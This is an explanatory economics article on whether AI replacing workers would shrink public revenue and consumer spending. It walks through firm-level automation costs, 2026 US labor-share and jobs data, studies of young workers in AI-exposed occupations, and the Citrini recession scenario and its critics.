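# Would AI-driven job displacement shrink public revenue and consumer demand?

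## What do economists agree on when a firm replaces workers with AI?

Job displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is the transfer of tasks from workers to software or machines. It need not lower total employment, since a displaced worker may find another job or keep the old one with different duties. Displacement matters beyond the workplace because the wages employers pay are also income that households spend and governments tax. Taxes on labor generate two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a brief from the research organization RAND. If AI took over a large part of the country's work, employers' costs would fall, but the effect on their sales and on tax receipts is much less clear.

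*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) traces the worry that machines will replace workers from the Luddites, who smashed stocking frames in 1811, to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned of technological unemployment in 1930. Economists today disagree about what AI will do to whole countries, but they disagree much less about how a single firm decides whether to replace workers with AI and the ways that decision can affect other workers.

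### The firm's decision

Suppose an employer pays $100,000 a year in wages and benefits for one worker, and an AI system can do the same work equally well for $30,000. Switching saves $70,000 a year. Economic models of automation start from a comparison like this, then add the costs that the advertised price leaves out.

A firm that uses AI may still have to pay people to check its work. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a person takes one hour to do a task, while the AI method needs some computing power plus a fraction of an hour of human review and correction. The firm picks whichever method delivers an acceptable result for less. If the wage is $50 an hour and review takes a fifth of an hour, review costs $10, so the firm hands the task to AI only if the computing costs $40 or less. More tasks meet that condition as computing becomes cheaper or more efficient. If the firm must also pay a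 fixed sum to build AI into its work, the discounted savings of later years have to cover it. The employer in the example would need at least three years of savings to recover a one-off cost of $210,000.

Integrating AI also tends to get harder as a firm automates more tasks. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) assumes that each successive task costs more to integrate than the last, so a firm automates until the integration cost of the next task equals the saving from automating it. If that cost rose steadily from zero for the easiest task to $140,000 for the hardest, a firm that saved $70,000 per task before integration costs would automate half its tasks.

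A task that AI can do is not always worth automating. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often automation is worthwhile for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They asked workers and experts how accurate each of 420 tasks in 263 occupations has to be, then compared the cost of reaching that accuracy with the labor it would save. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest arrangement is often a system that does part of a task and leaves the rest to a person. For firms that each build their own system, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. The figure rises sharply when many firms share one system, and Li and colleagues expect it to be considerably larger for language models and other general systems, which cover far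 more kinds of work. The study is better evidence that some tasks AI can do are not worth automating than of how large that share is today.

AI is not always cheaper than workers. *AI can cost more than human workers now* (Axios, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that computing cost his team "far beyond the costs of the employees". But his team works on deep learning, which requires computing whether or not it replaces anyone. The AI company Anthropic (2025) found evidence pointing the other way in a broader sample, the tasks business customers give its model Claude when they pay by the amount of text processed. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated usage. Anthropic infers that businesses choose tasks by what the model does well and what the result is worth, and that price matters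 little. A correlation across tasks cannot prove this, but it is consistent with the savings on suitable tasks being large compared with the AI bill.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists usually use Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model to analyze how this decision affects the demand for labor. The model treats production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This displacement effect, on its own, lowers the demand for labor and workers' share of income.

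Two effects counteract the displacement of workers. The first is a productivity effect. Cheaper production lets firms charge less and sell more, and frees money for other purchases. Both raise demand for labor in tasks that machines have not taken over. The second is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework it always raises both labor demand and labor's share of income.

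The size of the productivity effect depends on how buyers respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that firms may add staff if demand for their output grows enough, and cut staff if it does not. If AI halves the time a software company's support staff need for each customer's problem, the company will employ as many people as before only if the number of problems doubles. The effect also depends on how much the firm saves. If the AI in the earlier example cost $95,000 instead of $30,000, the employer would still replace the worker, but only $5,000 would be left to create demand for other people's labor. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, following Acemoglu and Restrepo, call this "so-so" automation.

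Economists with very different expectations use this framework because the balance of its three effects is an empirical question. Esposito and Zhang stress reinstatement, citing an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the same research for its finding that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and new work has not always kept pace. Acemoglu and Restrepo's breakdown of industry data fits the second reading better. They attribute slow employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

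The 60% figure also covers 78 years, which is longer than a career. Existing firms can cut staff as soon as AI works, whereas firms with new products have to develop them, find customers and set up distribution before they need many employees. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden jump in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after roughly seven years. In this model there is always enough demand, so the figures reflect the delay in creating work but not any loss of spending in the meantime.

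### Where the $100,000 goes

The employer in the example used to pay $100,000. It now pays $30,000 to an AI supplier and keeps the other $70,000, and neither sum disappears from the economy.

The supplier passes on most of the $30,000 it receives. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, about $17,400 of the $30,000 would go to data centers and, through them, to chipmakers, power companies and builders. Some of the money ends up as wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) includes this in a model where workers produce the AI itself, so growing use of AI draws people from other industries into making it. Some of the money ends up as profit, and in a country that imports its AI, much of it goes abroad.

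The employer can use the $70,000 it saves in four main ways: cut prices, raise the pay of the remaining staff, keep the money as profit for its owners, or invest it in equipment and new products. The choice depends largely on competition. If every rival can rent the same AI for $30,000, a firm that holds its old price loses customers, so firms pass the saving on to buyers. If one firm has a system that others lack, or faces few rivals, it can keep the money.

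What this does to spending depends on the recipients' marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Workers on average spend more of each dollar than wealthy shareholders do. For illustration, let workers and customers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and shareholders 40 cents, and let the whole $30,000 end up as wages somewhere in the AI industry. The displaced worker used to spend $90,000. If that worker has no new income yet, and taxes are set aside, the first round of spending looks like this:

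| Use of the $70,000 | Spending from the $70,000 | Spending from the $30,000 | Change in total spending | Tax base the $70,000 enters first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | $63,000 | $27,000 | none | none directly |
| Higher pay for other staff | $63,000 | $27,000 | none | wages |
| Profit for shareholders | $28,000 | $27,000 | −$35,000 | profits |
| Investment | $70,000 | $27,000 | +$7,000 | profits, less any deduction for the equipment |

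The amounts are at the original prices, so a price cut counts as extra purchases rather than a drop in sales. If the $30,000 went to the AI supplier's shareholders instead of its workers, every row would be $15,000 lower.

The employer would switch in all four rows, because $30,000 is less than $100,000 in each. So the decision economists agree on doesn't determine what matters most for the country, which is who ends up with the money and what they do with it.

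There is little evidence on how the savings are actually split. Using industry accounts from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels found in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that industries that use AI more intensively charge purchasers less, partly because of lower labor and materials costs. That suggests some savings reach customers, although heavy users of AI may differ in other ways that also hold prices down. David Kelly, chief global strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, was more doubtful in April 2026. Axios, in *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*, quoted his view that most corporations had probably not yet saved much with the newest models, and were even less likely to have passed savings on. Both can be right if early savings were small and confined to certain industries.

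The last column of the table covers the tax base, which is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. Displacement removes $100,000 from the base for wage taxes. Profit adds $70,000 to a different base, usually taxed at a different rate, while a price cut adds nothing to any income tax base because cheaper goods don't count as taxable household income. Revenue can therefore fall even when spending doesn't, as in the first row.

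The example also illustrates the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it in *Estimating the US labor share* by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period. Before the switch, all of the $100,000 was compensation. If the employer keeps the saving as profit, only the AI industry's $30,000 is still compensation, and the labor share in this example drops from 100% to 30%. If the employer pays the saving to the remaining staff, the labor share stays at 100%.

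### From one firm to a whole economy

After the switch, the firm produces as much as before with one fewer worker, and the displaced worker is free to produce something else. This raises the country's potential output, which is what the economy would produce if everyone who wanted work at the going wage had it. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defines potential output as the maximum sustainable output given the economy's labor, capital and productivity. Actual output rises only if another employer hires the worker, and employers hire when they expect to sell more. Sales depend on aggregate demand, the total spending of households, firms, government and foreign buyers.

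Even if every firm makes a sound decision, the combined result may not be sound. The best-known example is the paradox of thrift, which Keynes set out in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). If a hundred households each earn $1,000 a month by selling things to one another, and all of them decide to spend $900 and save $100, every income falls to $900 and nobody saves anything, because each household's spending is another's income. Keynes wrote that such an attempt to save "necessarily defeats itself". A single household can ignore the effect of its spending on its own income because that effect is tiny, but when all households cut their spending, the combined effect is large enough to cancel their saving.

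Thrift lowers income only when investment does not rise enough to offset the lost spending. In Keynes's account, a whole community's saving always equals its investment, so the households could have saved more if someone had invested more at the same time, for instance by borrowing their money to build a factory.

Wages fit the same pattern. A firm that cuts its wage bill loses few sales as a result, because its former employees did most of their shopping elsewhere. When thousands of firms cut their wage bills at once, each may lose sales because the others' former employees have less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyze this loss as a demand externality, a cost that falls on firms other than the one that causes it. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, call the outcome a "paradox of productivity", in which automation that is rational for each firm can reduce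 the sales and profits of all of them. In their model, workers spend everything they earn and capitalists save part of their income, so a shift toward profits can weaken demand even as potential output rises. Weak sales then discourage investment too, which makes the favorable last row of the table less dependable than it looks. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, and that monetary and fiscal policy could turn the same advance in AI into a boom.

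Automation is only partly comparable to thrift, because a household that saves more cuts its spending without lowering production costs, while a firm that automates lowers those costs and leaves someone with $70,000. Spending could fall as a result, but other outcomes are possible. A severe fall would require that the money go mostly to people who save it, that investment not make up the difference, and that displaced workers go without comparable income for some time.

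### Jobs, spending and public revenue

In public debate about AI, people often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the number of jobs falls, whether total spending falls, and whether public revenue falls.

Public revenue can come under strain even when no jobs are lost. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds pressure on government budgets in a model where the workforce is fixed and fully employed. Displacement in that model means only that tasks move to capital, which shifts income from labor to capital and workers from one sector to another. Jobs can also disappear without a fall in spending, as in the table's cases where the employer cuts prices or invests.

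Total wages can hold steady even if labor's share of the economy falls steeply. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) discusses an extreme scenario for 2030 by Anthropic's economics team, in which the labor share falls from 60% to 45.2% while the economy grows 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI. He points out that 45% of an economy a third larger is almost the same total labor income as 60% of the economy without AI. That income could, however, be shared among fewer workers on higher pay. If tax rates and the spread of pay stayed the same, taxes on wages would raise roughly the same revenue, but it would be a smaller fraction of the economy. Whether that leaves a shortfall depends on how much other taxes raise from the larger economy and what public services cost by then.

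## Has AI displacement reached the national statistics?

US statistics for late 2026 show weak hiring and a record-low labor share, but no broad loss of jobs to AI. The clearest sign of displacement is among a small group of people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of this group's trouble AI has caused.

### Jobs and layoffs

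US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.4% in February, according to Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*. The job count comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can stay low even when some people lose their jobs.

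Neither figure points to AI in particular. Job losses from AI should show up first in the industries that use it most, such as software and finance, but Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that employment changed little in every major industry. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to interest rates and inflation. A single month's figure is also weak evidence. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the September estimate was revised from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000, a change more than nine times as large as November's loss.

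The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the reasons companies give for layoffs, counted about 55,000 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025, under 5% of the 1.2 million cuts announced that year. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, so even three times as many AI layoffs would be less than 1% of the total. The tally can be wrong in either direction. The French Treasury warned in June 2026 that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs they make for other reasons. Other firms replace people with AI without saying so, or leave jobs unfilled when someone quits.

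### Young workers in exposed occupations

Leaving jobs unfilled hurts people who are just starting work, and three studies published in 2026 looked for this effect. The most detailed, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, splits them into five groups, and compares the groups' job growth since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

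Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

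The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not start leaving or losing them more often. Base pay barely diverged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. For the youngest workers, only the first kind of use was associated with falling employment. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

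Other findings in the same paper weaken the case. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may remove the effect of something other than AI, such as the pandemic's damage to education, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, they gained 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, leaving about 17 points to explain.

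The biggest doubt is whether the ADP payroll sample represents the country, since it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, which covers the whole population, the gap for the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points over about the same period. The survey deserves more weight on a national question, although it stops in 2024 and the ADP gap has widened since. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research that found effects similar to ADP's on the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the US and the UK.

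*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, studied hires and departures on permanent contracts in France from January 2019 to March 2026. The study combined administrative records with a Banque de France survey of firms' AI use, and used a language model to rate how well AI could perform each occupation's tasks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the most exposed occupations after November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. As in the US, the gap narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

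The drop in hiring did not clearly reduce employment. Departures of young workers from permanent jobs fell 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, a gap almost as wide as the one in hiring. Firms may therefore have hired less partly because fewer people left and needed replacing. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* summary also reports that firms with intensive AI use do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

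Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for the drop in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' account of the same study says hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measure different things. The American figure counts people in jobs, while the French one counts new permanent contracts, which can fall by a quarter without a similar fall in the number of young employees. But the studies do disagree about what happened in less exposed occupations. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in those occupations grew, so something specific to exposed work seems to have caused the decline. In Canada, and to a lesser degree in France, hiring also fell in occupations where AI can do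 little, so a general slowdown must explain part of the decline there.

Even if AI caused the entire American gap, the direct effect on national income would be small. The two most exposed groups accounted for 57% of jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, and that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. The missing jobs are at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, and a smaller share of total pay because young workers earn less than average. This figure excludes effects that reach exposed and unexposed workers alike, such as a general fall in spending, because comparing the two groups cancels them out.

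### The record-low labor share

In the third quarter of 2026, 53.0% of US nonfarm business output went to workers as compensation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on November 5. That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947, and down from 65% in the early 1950s. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, had correctly reported a record low of 54.1% for the first quarter, but the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release of June 4 revised that figure to 53.7%.

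Models of automation predict a falling labor share, but the share can also fall without AI. It falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 4.5%, output per hour rose 2.1%, and the prices businesses received for their output rose 4.1%. Subtracting the last two from the first gives a fall in the labor share of about 1.7%, close to the 1.6% in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) data. This decline equals a little under one percentage point of output.

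The price increase is unusual here, since prices rose only 2.4% in 2025 as a whole. If AI were letting firms produce much more with each worker, productivity should be growing unusually fast, but its 2.1% growth is slightly below the average of 2.2% since 1947. Most of the recent fall in the labor share therefore seems to result from prices rising faster than labor costs, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. AI could still be contributing by weakening workers' bargaining power, which would hold down pay without raising productivity.

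The labor share is also an imperfect measure. Everything that is not compensation lowers it, including depreciation, interest, and taxes on production and imports as well as profit, so higher tariffs can reduce the labor share without making any company more profitable. Statisticians cannot observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so they assume that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. They also revise the numbers a lot. In June 2026 they cut their estimate of annualized growth in hourly pay for the last quarter of 2025 from 6.3% to 3.7%, and in November they raised it to 6.0%.

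The long decline from 65% mostly predates language models. Talking Points Memo says immigration policy, corporate tax cuts and weaker unions made it worse, but those claims need the same scrutiny as the AI explanation.

### Tax receipts

Total wages are still growing despite the lower labor share. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours worked rose 0.2% and hourly compensation rose 4.5%, so businesses' total payments to workers grew by about 4.7%. By the same calculation, payments to everyone else grew by about 8.4%. The wage tax base was still growing in dollars, but more slowly than the economy.

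US tax collections for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September, are consistent with this. Individual income and payroll taxes, mostly withheld from paychecks, brought in about $4.4 trillion, over 6% more than the year before. Corporate income tax receipts fell about 15%, to roughly $450 billion. A shift of income from wages to profits should raise corporate receipts, but a tax law passed in July 2025 let companies deduct the cost of equipment and research immediately. A company spending heavily on AI servers can therefore report high profits to its shareholders and owe little tax that year.

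Capital gains taxes take even longer to appear in the data. The Treasury does not report them separately, and investors usually pay them when they file their returns the following spring. Tax on gains from AI shares sold in 2025 therefore reached the Treasury mainly in 2026, when the new law also cut what many households owed. Any estimate of AI's effect on 2026 receipts has to separate it from the effect of those tax cuts.

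*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, by the technology think tank ITIF, calculates that the labor share would have to fall about five percentage points in one year, from 57% to 52%, before federal revenue shrank in dollars. Economic growth would make up for smaller declines. ITIF measures the labor share differently, so its levels are not comparable with those above, but the recent fall of under one point a year is much too small to shrink revenue. ITIF's model also overstates the loss from a given fall in the labor share, because it collects no extra tax on the income that moves to capital. This is a weak test, though, because revenue can grow in dollars and still fall behind the cost of public services.

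### How much growth comes from building AI?

Building AI adds to spending, regardless of how AI later affects jobs. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. His figure includes spending unrelated to AI and does not subtract imported equipment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment accounted for roughly 40% of growth over the first three quarters. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put its contribution to 2025 growth close to zero.

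Imports explain most of the gap between these estimates. When a US company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, which leaves US output unchanged. Data center construction happens in the US, but spending on it was running at only about $40 billion a year in mid-2025, just over 0.1% of the economy. The chips and servers inside cost far more than the buildings. Furman also cautioned that his figure does not show how much the economy would have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other investment higher.

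The CBO assumes that using AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). An effect that small would be impossible to detect in a single year's figures.

### How displaced workers fared in the past

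If displacement spreads, its effect on consumer spending and tax revenue will depend heavily on the income replacement rate, the fraction of a displaced worker's lost wages that a new job, benefits or other income replaces. Past job losses give some idea of what to expect.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed Pennsylvanians who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and lost their jobs in the early 1980s, when their firms were shrinking fast. About six years later, these workers still earned around 25% less than if they had kept their jobs. The losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms. Since the sample included only people with some earnings every year, the average leaves out anyone who never worked again.

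The earnings people lose after a layoff also depend on the state of the economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated how much men with at least three years in a job lose over the two decades after a mass layoff. The loss was worth 1.4 years of their former earnings when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

These studies cover layoffs of all kinds. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied automation specifically in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, at different times in different cities. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young American women. Women who came of age after the change were as likely to work as those who came before them, because clerical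 and service jobs grew. But ten years after the change, women who had been operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

Recovery can also fail for whole communities. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that hit US manufacturing from the 1990s. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income in the affected areas fell by about $550 per adult, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person. In later work, they found that employment there was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after import growth leveled off.

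The Pennsylvania results suggest that experienced workers who find new jobs eventually replace about 75% of their lost earnings, but less in the first years. Evidence from the China shock suggests that benefits replace only about a tenth, so most of the replacement has to come from new jobs.

These rates make a large difference in the earlier example of the $100,000 worker, where spending fell by $35,000 if the employer kept its saving as profit and the worker had no new income. If the worker spends 90 cents of each dollar earned, a new job paying about $39,000 would close the gap, and one paying $75,000 would raise total spending. This depends on an employer offering such a job, and the Pennsylvania workers and the telephone operators were looking for work when most other employers were not automating.

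The young people in the ADP data, who were never hired, are better compared with graduates who start work in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian graduates who did so earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss faded over roughly ten years. Young workers can move to other occupations more easily than a 50-year-old machinist can, provided AI does not close off those occupations too.

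### What could still go unnoticed

AI has not caused a national slump so far. Business output grew 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and total pay also grew. Prices were rising fast enough that economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates after the weak November jobs report, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). A serious shortage of spending would normally slow inflation and call for lower rates.

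A slow loss of jobs would be much harder to see. In one of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, AI eventually reduces the number of workers by 2%, with unemployment one percentage point higher and labor force participation one point lower than they would otherwise have been. If that happened evenly over the 30 years they consider, unemployment would rise by about 0.03 points a year, but sampling error can move the monthly rate by 0.2 points. Their most severe scenario, in which AI reduces the number of workers by 6%, would be nearly as hard to detect in its first few years.

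The data also cannot rule out a loss of consumer spending that AI investment is currently offsetting. If firms are displacing workers and building data centers at the same time, total spending can look healthy until construction slows.

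## If wages shrink, who buys what the economy produces?

The best-known description of AI layoffs leading to a slump is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research. The essay grew out of an idea by its co-author Alap Shah, chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management, and is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on two years of crisis. Its authors call it a scenario, not a prediction, but it alarmed investors. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman thought it might have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index the Monday after it came out.

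### The Citrini scenario

The trouble starts in software. Companies can use AI coding tools to build programs they used to rent, or can threaten to, so software vendors have to cut their prices. The vendors then lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and because vendors usually charge per user, a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licenses. Layoffs spread to other office work. In one of the essay's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its combined spending on employees and AI has fallen by $15 million.

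Most displaced workers find other jobs at much lower pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber, and newcomers like her push down existing drivers' earnings. Those who still have office jobs save more in case they are laid off too. As sales weaken, firms protect their profits by automating further, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini Research describes this as a loop "with no natural brake", since AI keeps improving whatever happens to sales.

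By the second quarter of 2027 the US is in recession, and debt makes it worse. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing subscriptions. When those companies start to default, much of the loss falls on life insurers that hold the loans, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 stock index is down 38%, and federal revenue has been running 12% below forecast. More borrowers in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle are falling behind on their mortgages, though a national mortgage crisis is still only a possibility.

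Actual unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the scenario would now need a rise of 6.2 percentage points in about 19 months. In the Great Recession, unemployment rose 5 points in 22 months. That makes the timetable unlikely, but a slower version of the loop could still do a lot of damage.

The price of computing is at least one limit on this loop. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm's reply to the essay, points out that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use today. Growing demand would raise the price of computing until some tasks were cheaper to leave to people. There is already some sign of this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in 2026 that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though much better chips had since come out. Expensive computing would slow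 the layoffs, but it would not replace spending that displaced workers had already cut.

### Ghost GDP

The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" (gross domestic product) for output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". In its example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. The cluster adds to GDP, but it doesn't spend money on restaurant meals or houses as workers do.

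Taken literally, this is wrong. The cluster adds to GDP because someone pays for what it does, and every dollar paid becomes someone's income. GDP is also the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, so it cannot rise unless at least one of them does. Citadel Securities therefore objects that output cannot surge while total demand for it collapses.

This objection undermines the idea of ghost output but not the whole scenario. While the scenario's GDP is still growing, companies are investing record profits in AI, so investment can keep total spending up as consumers cut back. Once the recession begins, output falls along with demand, which is consistent with accounting rules.

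All output is someone's income, in a slump as well as in a boom. Suppose an economy could produce $100 of goods, but at that level of income households plan to buy $80 of them and firms plan to invest $10. If firms produce the full $100, $10 of goods go unsold. Statisticians count unsold stock as investment, so the accounts balance, but firms did not plan this investment and will now produce less. That lowers incomes, so households buy less. If they cut their purchases by 50 cents for each dollar of income they lose, production settles at $80, where households buy $70 and firms invest $10. The accounts balance at $80 as they did at $100, although the economy is producing a fifth less than it could.

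Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* traces the idea that production pays for itself to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who wrote in 1803. If Joe makes shoes and Sally makes pizza, each can pay for the other's product with their own. But if neither is sure that the other will buy, both may give up their trades and pick wild berries. Whether AI would cause a shortage of demand therefore depends on who would plan to spend the money that workers no longer receive.

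### What could replace workers' spending

Krugman argues that lower prices would leave other people with more to spend. If AI makes a service cheaper, its customers can spend the savings on something else, and he sees no reason why disrupting part of the economy should reduce overall demand.

Many details in the essay support Krugman. In the scenario, AI programs shop around for insurance, avoid card fees of 2–3%, and push the commission for a home buyer's agent down from 2.5–3% to under 1%. The essay describes what insurers, card companies and estate agents lose, but includes little about what their customers gain. On a $500,000 house, cutting the commission from 2.5% to 1% saves the buyer or seller $7,500. Krugman reads the essay as mainly about middlemen like these, and his reply is convincing on that subject.

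The argument is less convincing on layoffs. If employers keep the savings as profit, prices do not fall and customers have nothing extra to spend. Krugman also allows for one exception, in which people who lose from AI might carry so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, though he says there is no evidence of this. But debt is central to the second half of the scenario, which involves $13 trillion of mortgages that lenders approved on the basis of borrowers' salaries, and cheaper goods do not reduce mortgage payments.

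When employers keep the money they save on wages, the firms' owners could spend it instead. Citadel Securities concedes that people spend a smaller share of capital income than of wages, but notes that they still spend some of it, and that governments can tax profits and firms can reinvest them. How much of workers' lost spending this would replace depends on how much owners spend and whether anyone invests the rest.

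Foreign buyers could also make up for lost spending in one country, but not in all countries at once. In the Citrini scenario, India's software industry, which exports more than $200 billion of services a year, loses contracts because AI can write code for little more than the cost of electricity. If the AI comes from the US, American exports rise, but Indian workers have less to spend.

Governments can support spending by sending money to households or buying more themselves. Shah has called for a tax on AI windfall gains to protect consumption, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). In the essay, unemployment passes 10% while Congress is still arguing about what to do. That delay is one of the scenario's weaker assumptions, since Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief in March 2020, within weeks of the first pandemic layoffs.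 The economist Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that a rapid rise in unemployment of even 2–3% would become a national emergency. He worries more about people moving slowly into worse-paid jobs, with no single month looking bad enough to force a response.

### How much do richer households save and spend?

Richer households save a much larger share of their income. In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes estimated that US households in the bottom fifth by income saved less than 5% of their total income, while the top 5% saved more than 40%. Richer households also save more of each extra dollar, which matters more here, but the study found that this gap was smaller.

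How much owners spend also depends on how profits reach them. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi followed Swedish shareholders in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (2020). When share prices rose, people in the poorer half by wealth spent about 23 cents of each extra dollar, while the richest 30% spent about 3 cents. All groups spent a larger share of dividends than of gains in share prices. If AI companies keep their profits and their share prices rise, owners may spend much less than the 40 cents in the dollar assumed in the example of the $100,000 worker. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares, so most of the gains would go to people who spend little of them.

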